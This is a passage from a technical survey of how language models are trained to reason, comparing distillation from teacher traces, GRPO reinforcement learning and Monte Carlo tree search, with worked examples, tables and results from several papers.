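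Neither of these comparisons includes tree search. The closest thing to a test of it is comparing results from two papers. rStar-Math and DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. rStar-Math's policy reached 26.7% on AIME 2024 by itself and 53.3% with search at test time. Chen, Min and colleagues measured the distilled model at 52.0% with one trace per problem.

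So training on R1's traces brought the small model about as far as rStar-Math had come with search at both training and test time. Even a single trace from the distilled model took considerable compute, averaging about 13,000 tokens. rStar-Math's dataset contains tidy solutions with code, while R1's contains long traces full of checks and changes of approach, from a far more capable model. The comparison therefore shows that a strong teacher beat search with a weak policy, but leaves open what search would add with a strong policy.

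### What matters in a distilled dataset

Once distillation had become standard, researchers began to ask which parts of the procedure mattered. Some tried training on very little data. Muennighoff and colleagues' s1 dataset has only about 1,000 examples, built around carefully chosen hard questions, but training on it improved the model. This fits Min and colleagues' idea that a capable model can already plan, check and correct itself, and mostly needs training examples that combine these abilities in one long answer.

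In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) instead ran more than 1,000 experiments to find the best recipe for a large dataset. In each, they varied one choice, built a dataset of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it and averaged the model's scores on eight maths, code and science tests. Performance kept rising as the dataset grew, so 1,000 good traces are a start, but a larger set works better.

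They found, surprisingly, that Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, the usual choice, even though R1 is larger and scores 8 to 23 points higher on several tests. Students that learned maths from QwQ's traces averaged 71.6% on maths tests, compared with 64.8% for students of R1. A good teacher has to be strong enough to solve the questions, but beyond that its test scores are a poor predictor of how well its students will do.

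They tried 1, 4 and 16 samples per question while holding the size of the dataset fixed. Sixteen answers to each of about 2,000 questions worked roughly as well as one answer to each of 31,600, and somewhat better in maths. One attraction of a tree is that it yields several different solutions to the same question, but independent samples from a strong teacher already appear to offer plenty of variety.

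The most awkward result concerns filtering, which seems central to the method. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers to maths questions, filtered the set down to half its size in various ways, and compared the student models trained on each half.

| Which answers they kept | Average on maths tests |
|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 65.6 |
| A random half | 64.8 |
| Answers without long paragraphs | 64.5 |
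| The shortest answers | 63.7 |
| Answers entirely in English | 63.1 |
| Answers that a GPT model judged correct | 61.4 |

The standard errors are about one point, so most of these differences could be noise, but removing answers judged wrong clearly did not help. This may be because a strong teacher makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, so the filter removes the questions most useful for training the student. A wrong trace may also contain thousands of tokens of good reasoning before its mistake. However, a GPT model is a less reliable judge than an answer key, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from exact checking.

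This weakens one of the arguments for search. Zhang and colleagues wanted tree search because checking only the final answer lets bad steps through. If discarding wrong answers barely matters when the teacher is strong, labelling individual steps probably matters less too, at least when fine-tuning a much weaker student.

Choosing questions mattered more than choosing answers. For maths and science, the best rule was to have a model answer each question and keep those with the longest answers. For code, it was to keep the questions a model rated hardest. Guha and colleagues then scaled up to 1.2 million examples, with 16 answers per question, QwQ as the teacher and no answer filter. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 38.0% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

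### Distillation on the student's own outputs

In the methods described so far, the student learns from text the teacher wrote. When it answers a question alone, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls this a mismatch between training and use, and notes that the student never learns to recover from its own errors. The problem is worse for longer answers. If each step has a 2% chance of taking the student somewhere the teacher's traces never went, there is an 87% chance of this happening within 100 steps.

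A run of papers in 2026 deals with this by letting the student do the writing. In on-policy distillation, the student samples a trace, and the teacher then gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point in it. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) writes the loss for a trace of N tokens as

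loss = (1/N) × Σ D(teacher's next-token probabilities, student's next-token probabilities)

where both models see the question and everything the student has written so far. D is a divergence, a number that is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they separate. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p × ln(p/q), with p for the teacher and q for the student.

In the rectangle example, suppose the student has just written "4 and 6 give 24, still too big" and can either try 3 and 7 or switch approach. The teacher gives these options probabilities of 80% and 20%, while the student gives them 30% and 70%. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7) = 0.53. If training brings the student to 70% and 30%, the divergence falls to 0.03, and the student has learned to favour another guess at the point where it would usually have switched approach.

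The teacher's probabilities do some of what search was meant to do by providing guidance at every token of an unfinished solution, without rollouts or a value model. This guidance is only the teacher's estimate, though, while a rollout ends in an answer that a verifier can check.

It is also least reliable where the student most needs it. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that small differences between the two models compound until the student drifts into text that the teacher would never have produced, where the teacher's predictions about how to continue are not very useful. The proposed remedy is to sample from a geometric mixture of the two models, which raises each model's probabilities to a power and multiplies them. With equal weights, the mixture in the rectangle example would try 3 and 7 about 57% of the time, between the student's 30% and the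 teacher's 80%. A separate proposal model learns to imitate the mixture so that sampling stays fast.

The teacher can also be the same model as the student, with extra information. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) describes earlier work on this self-distillation, in which only the teacher receives the correct answer, a successful solution or feedback from the environment. Usually the teacher evaluates each trace without access to the student's other attempts at the same question. The paper's method also gives the teacher those successful and failed attempts.

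Researchers still use teacher-written data and are looking for ways to get it with less compute. One source is the traces left over from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version of R1 that learned without any fine-tuning first, for 10,400 steps with 512 traces each, or about 5.3 million traces in total. In the usual form of distillation, the finished teacher then writes new traces for the student. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (November 2026) proposes reusing the saved ones instead. These come from many versions of the teacher, and even correct traces from early versions may lack habits that the teacher picked up later, so researchers still have to select which correct traces the student should copy.

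### The limits of copying a teacher

A student model learns the teacher's bad habits along with its good ones. The five-step rectangle trace from the start of this report contains wasted guesses, but it would pass an answer check because it ends in the right answer. Some selection rules even favour long traces. Min and colleagues removed relatively short ones because training on longer ones tended to produce better students. When Chen, Min and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, its answers became slightly shorter as its accuracy rose. They suggested that the model was dropping redundant steps it had learned from its training data.

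*Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* treats the small student, not the larger teacher, as the more verbose model, and has the teacher condense the student's traces. Picking the shortest of several samples takes less compute, and in Guha and colleagues' table it reduced accuracy little or not at all. But a filter can only choose among whole traces, so it can't remove two useless steps from a trace and keep the rest.

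The need for a stronger teacher is harder to avoid, and a laboratory that already has the strongest model available has no such teacher. Min and colleagues' best student scored 46.7% on AIME, slightly below its two teachers, which scored 50.0% and 52.5%. Jiang and colleagues' policy gained nothing from its own solutions. Self-distillation with a visible answer partly removes the need for a stronger teacher, since a model shown the answer can often explain it better than one that isn't, but it works only for questions somebody has already solved.

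Even small models can improve beyond what they learn from a teacher's traces. The reinforcement learning that shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers also raised its AIME 2024 score from 28.7% to 39.3%, with no new traces from any teacher.

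## Reinforcement learning, and the claim that a long trace already contains the search

Reinforcement learning on checked answers doesn't need a teacher model or a search tree. During 2025, many researchers began to see tree search as redundant because a model trained this way seems to search within a single long trace.

### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a lighter version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a value model alongside the policy. PPO uses the value model's prediction to judge whether an attempt went better than expected. GRPO instead compares the attempt with others at the same question.

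Suppose a model answers the rectangle question eight times and gets it right twice. Right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.43. Each trace then receives an advantage, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes as

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

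The two right traces get about +1.73 each and the six wrong ones about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right traces and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to these numbers. The weights depend on how many attempts succeed:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
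| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success therefore has a large effect. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a common variant that drops such groups. The model learns little from very hard questions, since most of their groups contain no right answer.

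To keep updates small, GRPO stops adjusting a token's probability once it has moved by a set fraction, usually 20%. In a correct trace, a token that starts at 50% can rise to about 60% in one update, but one that starts at 1% can rise only to about 1.2%. This limits how quickly the model can learn to use unlikely tokens, including those that begin a new approach to a problem. *rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) raised the upper limit to 28% for this reason. It also removed a penalty in the original GRPO that keeps the policy close to a fixed reference model.

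Every token in a trace gets the same advantage. If one of the right answers came from the five-step rectangle trace, the wasted guess of 5 and 5 gets the same +1.73 as the step that solved the problem. Over many groups these errors should partly cancel, because useless steps also appear in wrong traces.

### What GRPO shares with tree search

Both methods resemble expert iteration, a loop in which a slow procedure (the expert) finds better answers than the policy gives alone, and the policy learns to imitate them. In AlphaZero, the expert is the policy combined with tree search.

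The expert can be much simpler. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which repeats rejection sampling in rounds. Each round samples from the latest model but fine-tunes the original one. The expert is only the policy plus a filter, but the filtered solutions are still better than the policy's average output.

There is also a mathematical connection. In 2020, Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues showed that AlphaZero's visit counts approximately solve a regularized policy optimization problem. Such a problem asks for the policy with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The PUCT rule gives a sense of why. Every visit to a branch lowers its exploration bonus, so after many visits the scores of all the branches level out at some common value α:

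mean reward + c × p × √N / (1 + n) = α

Rearranging gives the number of visits:

1 + n = c × p × √N / (α − mean reward)

The search visits each branch in proportion to the policy's probability p, scaled up if the branch's reward is high. For the rectangle's first steps A, B and C, the policy's probabilities were 60%, 30% and 10%, and the mean rewards were 0.75, 0.5 and 0. If those rewards held steady, 100 visits with c = 1.4 would give A roughly 88, B 11 and C 1. Training on these counts would make the policy favour A more strongly.

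*Kimi k1.5* (2025), Moonshot AI's report on its reasoning model, starts from a problem of the same type, applied to whole traces instead of single steps. Its ideal solution is

new probability ∝ current probability × exp(reward / τ)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. With τ = 1, a policy that was right 25% of the time would become right 48% of the time.

Unlike tree search, GRPO starts every attempt again from the question, so it can't retry one bad step and keep the good work before it. It also has no value model. Moonshot left one out partly to save compute, but also because it suspected that a value model would discourage useful trial and error. A good value model would give a low score to a step that contains an error, even if the model being trained then corrects the error and reaches the right answer. A reward on the final answer credits the whole trace, including the mistake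 and the recovery. This was a hypothesis, but it fits the idea that a model needs training in how to recover from mistakes.

Reinforcement learning also trains the model on wrong answers, which STaR discards. When Shang and colleagues discarded traces that ran past the length limit instead of marking them wrong, overlong traces became more common, possibly because many contained repetition that was no longer penalized.

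### The redundancy argument

The argument against an outside search has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A model can propose, test and abandon ideas within one long trace.
2. A reward on the final answer teaches the model when to do each of these.
3. Therefore, a separate search program adds little.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a separate program would find few good solutions that the search a model learns this way would miss.

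*Kimi k1.5* argues that a model could learn to carry out a search within a long trace. A search program records the partial solutions it has tried and the feedback on each, and uses this record to decide what to try next. The record can be written as text, so a model with a long enough context (the amount of text it can take into account at once) could learn to write it, choosing what to try next as it goes. Extra tokens would then serve as extra search steps. Moonshot trained with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that performance kept improving with length. The model scored 77.5% on AIME 2024, slightly above the 74.4% the paper lists for OpenAI's o1.

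This shows that a model can reach that level without tree search, but not what tree search would have added. Reinforcement learning also did not have to teach the model to search from scratch, because Moonshot had first fine-tuned it on a small set of long traces written to include planning, evaluation, reflection and exploration.

rStar2-Agent is interesting partly because of who made it. Its team includes the lead author of rStar-Math, but the newer project used reinforcement learning. Shang and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and fine-tuned it only to follow instructions and use tools. At that point it solved 3.3% of AIME 2024. After 300 steps of reinforcement learning it reached 72.1%, and after 510 steps 80.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1.

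The training took a week on 64 GPUs, or about 450 GPU-days. rStar-Math had needed about four times as many GPU-days, on mostly older chips, to reach 53.3% with search switched on. The comparison isn't fair to tree search because the newer project started from a larger and better model, but the team's change of direction is easy to understand.

However, rStar2-Agent can check its work outside its own trace by writing Python code, running it and reading the result. That seems to help a lot. Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, Shang and colleagues' method reached 69.4% on AIME 2024 after 700 steps, while DAPO, a GRPO variant without tools, reached 50.0% after more than 5,000. The first premise is therefore easier to defend for a model with a code interpreter than for one that can only check its work by writing more text.

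### Can one trace hold a search?

In January 2025, *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* still called it an open question in public research whether language models could carry out complex search within a single trace. The difficult part was backtracking, which it defined as abandoning an unfinished line of reasoning and returning to any earlier point.

Reasoning models clearly do something like this now. The rectangle trace has a small example, and real traces contain many. But a search program that abandons a branch continues from a clean copy of the earlier state, while a reasoning model can't erase its failed attempt, which stays in its context and can influence what it writes next. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises a study that found DeepSeek-R1 tends to keep returning to framings of a problem it has already explored. A search program with a record of visited states could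 avoid much of this repetition.

So the first premise holds in a weak sense. A trace can contain a search, but the search may be poor. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, divides reasoning into proposing, developing and checking ideas, and lists failures at every stage. Models produce many candidate approaches without following up the promising ones, write at great length about trivial problems, and keep checking after they have the right answer.

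### Does the reward teach when to switch and when to stop?

These failures are relevant to the second premise. If rewarding the final answer taught models to search well, underthinking and overthinking should be rare in models trained that way.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) coined the term "underthinking" in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview on hard maths and science questions, using another language model to divide each response into thoughts. Wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched thoughts 418% more often. Question difficulty probably explains some of this, since harder questions lead to both more errors and longer traces.

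Wang and colleagues tested whether the models had abandoned good ideas by showing each thought to two other models, along with the right answer, and asking whether the thought could lead to it. Over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one thought that passed. In one example, the first thought was sound and ended after 411 tokens, but the model wrote roughly 7,270 more tokens and finished with a guess.

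Judging errors could account for much of the 70% figure. In a test, the judges wrongly approved about 18% of bad thoughts. Long wrong responses often contain many thoughts, and if the judges made errors at that rate independently, a response with ten bad thoughts would have an 87% chance of having at least one approved.

Interventions give better evidence. Wang and colleagues made QwQ less likely to write words that start a new thought, and its accuracy rose on all their test sets without retraining. *SteadyThought* (2026) trained models to stay with promising thoughts. The models then wrote shorter responses and switched thoughts less often, even on problems they solved both before and after training, so at least some of the earlier switches had been unnecessary. *SmartSwitch* (2025) reports that underthinking becomes more frequent as problems get harder, which is presumably when a good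 idea is most worth keeping.

Overthinking is clearest on easy questions. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) counted how many times a model solved the same problem in one response. QwQ-32B-Preview produced two to four solutions in 76–80% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 59–63%, and both tended to produce more solutions on easier test sets. One QwQ response contained 13 solutions.

Newer models still overthink. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (October 2026) reports substantial overthinking in all six models it examined on maths, science and programming questions. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found that phrases signalling unproductive self-reflection were more common in a small NVIDIA model's wrong traces than in its right ones of similar length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

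Both problems may survive training because of how GRPO assigns credit. If a trace reaches the answer after 1,000 tokens and continues for another 7,000 to check it, it gets the same reward as one that stopped at the answer. And if a trace contains a good idea but abandons it and ends in a wrong answer, training lowers the probability of the whole trace, including the good idea.

Both teams that built reasoning models had to work around this. Moonshot saw responses grow much longer during reinforcement learning and added a length reward. Among correct answers to the same question, the shortest gets +0.5 and the longest −0.5. Wrong answers get no bonus for being short but can still lose up to 0.5 for being long. The length reward could slow learning early in training, so Moonshot switched it on later.

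Shang and colleagues found that traces with correct answers also contain mistakes. When they trained their 14-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO, the error rate among tool calls in correct traces fell at first, then stayed at about 10%. To reduce these errors, they sampled 32 traces per question and trained on 16, choosing incorrect traces at random but favouring correct ones with few tool errors. This reduced errors, shortened responses and raised accuracy. It is also a modest form of selection among traces, which is part of what search was supposed to provide.

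They had less success with a rule against repetition, which lowered the model's scores. The rule often flagged sensible behaviour, such as running similar code on different inputs to check a result. Telling a useful check from a useless one seems to require knowing what the check contributes, and neither the final answer nor a simple rule about wording reveals that.

The second premise is therefore only partly true. Rewarding the final answer teaches models to check their work and change course often enough to greatly raise their scores, but not to do so efficiently. Cutting a detour or continuing an abandoned thought could improve many of the resulting traces.

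### New abilities, or more reliable ones?

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 5% to 60%. That is a large improvement if the model gets one attempt, but given 64 attempts, the untrained model would almost always have found the answer too. Researchers therefore compare models by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

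In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up with, and often overtook, their versions trained with reinforcement learning when both had enough attempts. Shang and colleagues cite this work as a possible explanation for why their model collapsed when they trained it past step 510. They tried more random sampling, longer responses, more tool calls, a higher clipping limit and a reset of the optimizer, but none of these helped. They suspected that the model had reached the limit of what it learned in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. That is plausible, but the collapse could have other causes, and one model's training run isn't enough to identify the right one.

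A more recent result shows a similar pattern. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) introduces a variant of GRPO that beats the original by 6.0 points on maths benchmarks with one attempt per problem, but by only 2.1 points with four. Most of the gain could therefore be in reliability. However, the comparison is between two trained models, and the 95% interval for the single-attempt gain is wide, from 1.6 to 10.6 points.

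*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning produced new and efficient strategies in models that could already backtrack. Its experiments used two puzzles, Countdown and Sudoku, so it is unclear how far the result extends to mathematics in ordinary language.

If Yue and colleagues are right, the case for search gets stronger. Reinforcement learning would then struggle most with problems the model almost never solves, because it has no signal to learn from when every sampled answer is wrong. Search could in principle find rare solutions by combining steps that the model manages separately, and training on those solutions might extend what it can do. If reinforcement learning does create new abilities, search is less necessary.

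### Stream of Search: learning from the mess

Some researchers accepted that a model should search inside its trace but didn't want to rely on rewards to teach it how. They ran a search program, wrote out its whole path as text, including the dead ends, and trained a model to reproduce that text.

Gandhi and colleagues did this for Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 74, 24, 36 and 44 can make 18, because 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. With four numbers, there are 24 options for the first move, 12 for the second and 4 for the third, which gives 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 sequences.

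Stream of Search used 12 simple search programs to generate 500,000 search traces, recording each state the program visited, each move it tried and each return to an earlier state. Only 57% of the traces reached a solution. A model with 250 million parameters, trained from scratch on these traces, solved 51.27% of new problems. An identical model, trained from scratch on 500,000 optimal solutions with no wrong turns, solved 25.73%, even though its training data contained many more correct solutions.

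The search model also improved when it trained on its own successes. Three rounds of STaR added about 5 points, and a reinforcement learning method with a value model added about 6. The improved models solved roughly 36% of the training problems that the search programs had failed on when Gandhi and colleagues built the dataset. They also solved about 4% of a harder set that had defeated all 12 programs. This is good evidence that a model can go beyond the searches it copied, at least in a simple game.

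The comparison with optimal solutions favours search, however, because a search trace tries many possibilities while an optimal solution makes only one attempt. If each attempt by the second model had an independent 25.73% chance of success, three attempts would solve 59% of problems, though real attempts are less independent than that. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* tested whether several short attempts would do as well as one long search and found that neither was better in general. The result depended on the task, the size of the model and how it was trained. The paper also found that copying a search can tie a model to that search's method and make its traces too wordy.

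Trace length was already a problem for Gandhi and colleagues, whose model had a limit of 4,096 tokens. With five starting numbers instead of four, a search trace can reach 60,000. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) points out that Gandhi and colleagues kept traces short by using weaker search programs. Writing out an entire tree would be infeasible in open-ended mathematics, which has no fixed list of moves.

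### ASTRO: search data after DeepSeek-R1

In July 2025, *ASTRO* (Kim, Goyal et al.) applied the idea to ordinary maths problems by writing out only a small part of each tree. Kim and colleagues wanted to turn Llama 3 models into reasoning models. Most open projects had copied traces from an existing reasoning model or started from models that already tended to check their own work. Llama 3 did not, and they wanted to see whether search could teach it to.

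They ran MCTS with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 20,700 problems. At each expansion, the model proposed eight next steps and completed 16 rollouts from each. The search ran for 32 passes, or as many as 4,096 rollouts per problem.

To turn a tree into a trace, they picked one path to the right answer and up to two paths to different wrong answers. The right path had to pass eight separate checks by the model for gaps and lucky guesses. The trace follows a wrong path before the right one, as in *O1 Replication Journey*, and here it goes back to the point where the two split. For the rectangle, it might assume the shape is a square and get √50, go back to "the sides add up to 10", and then use the identity to get √58. At the point of return they inserted a fixed phrase, "But wait, are we solving the problem correctly so far?", and the model wrote the rest of the transition.

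Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 36,100 of these traces, then applied a variant of GRPO. As a control, they trained a second copy on the same number of solutions from the same trees but without any wrong turns, and gave it the same reinforcement learning.

| Training of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 37.5 | 10.0 |
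| Direct solutions | 65.8 | 45.2 | 16.7 |
| Solutions with backtracking | 69.6 | 51.9 | 13.3 |
| Direct solutions, then reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 60.5 | 27.1 |
| Backtracking, then reinforcement learning | 81.8 | 64.4 | 30.0 |

(Elsewhere Kim and colleagues give 16.3% for the backtracking model's AIME score before reinforcement learning, which would make it level with the control.)

Backtracking helped only a little. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on backtracking solved ten more of the 500 MATH problems than the model trained on direct solutions, fewer than two more of the 40 on AMC and less than one more of the 30 on AIME. The direct-solution model achieved more than 85% of the total improvement on each test. Kim and colleagues also found that scores rose as the model backtracked more during training. This doesn't show that backtracking caused the gains, because almost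 anything that increases steadily during a successful training run will correlate with the scores.

Both sets of solutions again came from trees, so the control tests whether wrong turns are useful, not whether MCTS is a good way to find them. Independent samples from Llama-3.3 would also have included right and wrong solutions, and a model could have joined them in the same way. Part of the improvement may also be distillation, since Llama-3.3 is the stronger model and scored 26.7% on AIME before this training. When Kim and colleagues applied ASTRO to Llama-3.3 itself, its traces grew uncontrollably long during training and its scores collapsed.

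ASTRO relies less on search data than rStar-Math, which used its trees to supply better and better solutions over several rounds. ASTRO uses them to produce one set of examples that shows a model how to backtrack, and most of the remaining improvement comes from reinforcement learning. This could be useful to a developer who can't or doesn't want to distill another company's reasoning model. For anyone else, it is hard to recommend on these results, because DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model had already scored more than twice as high on AIME 2024. The gap is hard to interpret, though, because the two projects started from different models. A fairer test would fine-tune ASTRO's Llama model on 36,100 traces from R1 and then apply the same reinforcement learning.

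## The first objection: language allows too many next steps

One reason DeepSeek gave for abandoning tree search was that a language model has too many possible next steps. (The next section covers its other reason, the difficulty of training a value model.)

### What DeepSeek built

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the R1 report that Nature published in 2025, describes DeepSeek's attempt to use MCTS, which was inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero. DeepSeek prompted the policy to mark its reasoning steps with tags, which gave the search places to branch. It then used MCTS, guided by a pre-trained value model, to search for answers to a collection of questions. DeepSeek trained both the policy and the value model on the resulting question-answer pairs and repeated the process. rStar-Math ran a similar loop for four rounds.

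DeepSeek ran into trouble when it scaled up Monte Carlo tree search. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so there are roughly 10³¹ ways to play 20 moves. A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000, so there are about 10¹⁰⁰ ways to write 20 tokens, the length of an ordinary sentence. DeepSeek therefore limited how far the search could extend each node, but found that this could leave the model stuck in local optima, solutions that look best in the tree but are worse than others the search never tried.

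For example, suppose a problem has three possible openings, which the policy writes with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and only the third leads to the answer. If each node can have three children, there is a 73% chance that none of them uses the third opening, and a 22% chance that all three are versions of the first. Extra rollouts can't fix this, because the search can only choose among the children it has. Thirty independent samples would include the third opening 96% of the time.

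DeepSeek didn't report scores, tree sizes or the value of the limit, so outsiders can't tell how tight the limit was or how much harm it did. Other groups, including Xie and colleagues, made progress with narrow trees. DeepSeek cautioned that its failure "does not imply that these approaches are incapable" of producing good reasoning models.

### Many texts, fewer ideas

There are certainly a vast number of possible texts, but search would be hopeless only if there were also a vast number of different ideas worth trying, and that is much less clear.

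Nearly all of those 10¹⁰⁰ sequences are gibberish, and the policy gives them almost no probability. If the policy effectively chooses among 1.3 tokens at each position, a 20-token step has about 190 likely versions (1.3²⁰), many of which express the same idea in different words. A typical Go position has around 250 legal moves, and AlphaZero could search effectively because its policy gave most of them very little probability.

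Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, measured the repetition directly. They ran a tree search with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, the primary-school word problems, with 20 children per node. They converted the continuations into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and compared the embeddings of continuations that started from the same point. Most pairs had a similarity above 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. Continuations that were more alike tended to reach fewer distinct answers, with a correlation of about −0.5.

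Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, found the same problem in a search whose nodes included both "3+4=7" and "4+3=7". They grouped the children of 1,000 nodes by meaning and found that the number of children per group grew linearly with the total number of children. This implies that the number of groups levels off, so widening the search beyond a certain point mostly adds duplicates.

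Both results probably overstate the repetition on hard problems, because primary-school questions don't allow many approaches and embeddings can miss differences that matter in mathematics. Wang and colleagues noticed that the standard embedding model they started with was often insensitive to numbers, so it could rate a right calculation and a wrong one as nearly identical. Still, the evidence suggests that many of the branches in a language tree are wasted on rewordings.

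### Six wordings, six bonuses

The usual selection rule makes the waste worse. UCT's exploration bonus, c × √(ln N / n), depends on each branch's own visit count n. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, point out that this treats every new wording as unexplored, even if the search has already tried the same idea many times. They call this count fragmentation. (This is a different team from the one behind ReST-MCTS*.)

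One of their real search trees shows the problem. Branch A had eight visits. Branch B, with one visit, used the same substitution as A and reached the same quadratic equation. Branch C, also with one visit, used a product identity instead. With c = 1.4, A's exploration bonus is 0.75, while B and C each get 2.12. If A and B shared a visit count of nine, B's bonus would fall to 0.71, and only C, the one new idea, would keep the larger bonus.

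Their theorem measures the cost in a simpler setting called a bandit, in which a program repeatedly picks one of several actions and receives a reward. It assumes that:

- the actions fall into a fixed, finite set of groups, and all actions in a group have the same reward distribution;
- rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are independent of each other;
- the best group contains only one action;
- the program tries every action once, then picks the one with the highest mean reward plus √(2 ln t / n), where t is the current round.

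The theorem compares a program that counts visits to each action separately with one that knows the groups and counts visits to each group. Both keep a separate mean reward for every action. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. If an inferior group has m actions and its mean reward is Δ below the best, then after T rounds, for large T,

regret with separate counts ≈ 2 ln T × Σ m/Δ

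regret with shared counts ≈ 2 ln T × Σ 1/Δ

where both sums run over the inferior groups.

For example, suppose a good idea has a mean reward of 0.7 and one wording, while an inferior idea has a mean reward of 0.5 and six wordings. The program keeps returning to an inferior action until its bonus no longer makes up for the gap of 0.2, which happens when √(2 ln T / n) = 0.2, or n = 50 ln T. After a million rounds, n is about 691. If the six wordings share one count, the inferior idea gets 691 visits in total, for a regret of 138. If each wording has its own count, each gets 691 visits, for a total regret of 829, six times as much.

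A real search is far shorter. Zhang and colleagues limited their search to 24 passes per problem in training and 128 at test time, too few for the large-T formula to apply. But both rules are easy to run by hand for 24 rounds if we assume each action always returns its mean reward.

| Rounds | Visits to the inferior idea, separate counts | Visits to the inferior idea, shared counts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
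| 24 | 19 | 9 | 2.1 |
| 1,000,000 (from the formula) | 4,145 | 691 | 6.0 |

Even in the short search, sharing the counts triples the visits to the good idea, from 5 to 15. The penalty from fragmentation is still much smaller than the theorem's factor of six. The example also gives all the extra wordings to the wrong idea. In a short search, fragmentation can help if the right idea is the one with many wordings, and a good policy will often produce the most wordings for the right idea.

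Zhang and colleagues extend the result to trees where each path ends in a fixed reward. If every inferior idea along the best path has m wordings, keeping a separate count for each wording again wastes m times as much search in the long run.

### Learning which branches are familiar

In practice, the search has no list of which steps share an idea, so Zhang and colleagues' method, LPC-MCTS, replaces visit counts with learned pseudo-counts, which estimate how familiar a step is. The method computes them with a Coin-Flipping Network, a technique Sam Lobel and colleagues introduced in 2023.

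For each token the policy writes, the program pairs the model's hidden representation (the internal numbers it has computed at that point) with 20 new coin flips, each +1 or −1. A small added layer learns to predict the flips from the representation. Since the flips are random, the best prediction for a representation that has occurred n times is the average of its n past flips. The square of that average has an expected value of 1/n, so it is about 1/4 after four occurrences and 1/16 after sixteen. The program can therefore estimate the count from the size of the prediction. Similar representations get similar predictions, so two wordings of an idea can share some of their count.

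To score a whole step, the program averages these values over the least familiar 30% of its tokens, ignoring isolated ones, and inverts the average to get the step's pseudo-count. This pseudo-count replaces n in the UCT bonus, but the program still uses real visits to calculate mean rewards. Zhang and colleagues also use pseudo-counts to choose training data. For mathematics questions, they collect up to 12 finished traces for each and train on the 8 least familiar.

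The estimates are crude, but they partly reflect which branches are similar. In one geometry tree, two branches that continued the same algebraic expansion had pseudo-counts of 11.8 and 12.5, while a branch that used Stewart's theorem had 8.5. Across many trees, closeness in pseudo-count correlated only weakly with similarity in meaning (0.25 to 0.36). After 16 training updates on one branch, the pseudo-counts of siblings with the same approach rose by 5.5%, and those of siblings with a different approach fell by 3.2%. Similar branches therefore share counts far more loosely than in the theorem, where the sharing is exact.

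### Better search, or better training?

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics with two small Qwen models that could run Python code. They trained each model with reinforcement learning for 100 steps, using either traces from a tree or whole traces sampled independently with DAPO, the GRPO variant. They also tried DAPO with an entropy bonus, which gives extra weight to tokens the model was unsure about, and DAPO with MERCI, an earlier method that rewards novelty using the same kind of coin-flip counts but no tree.

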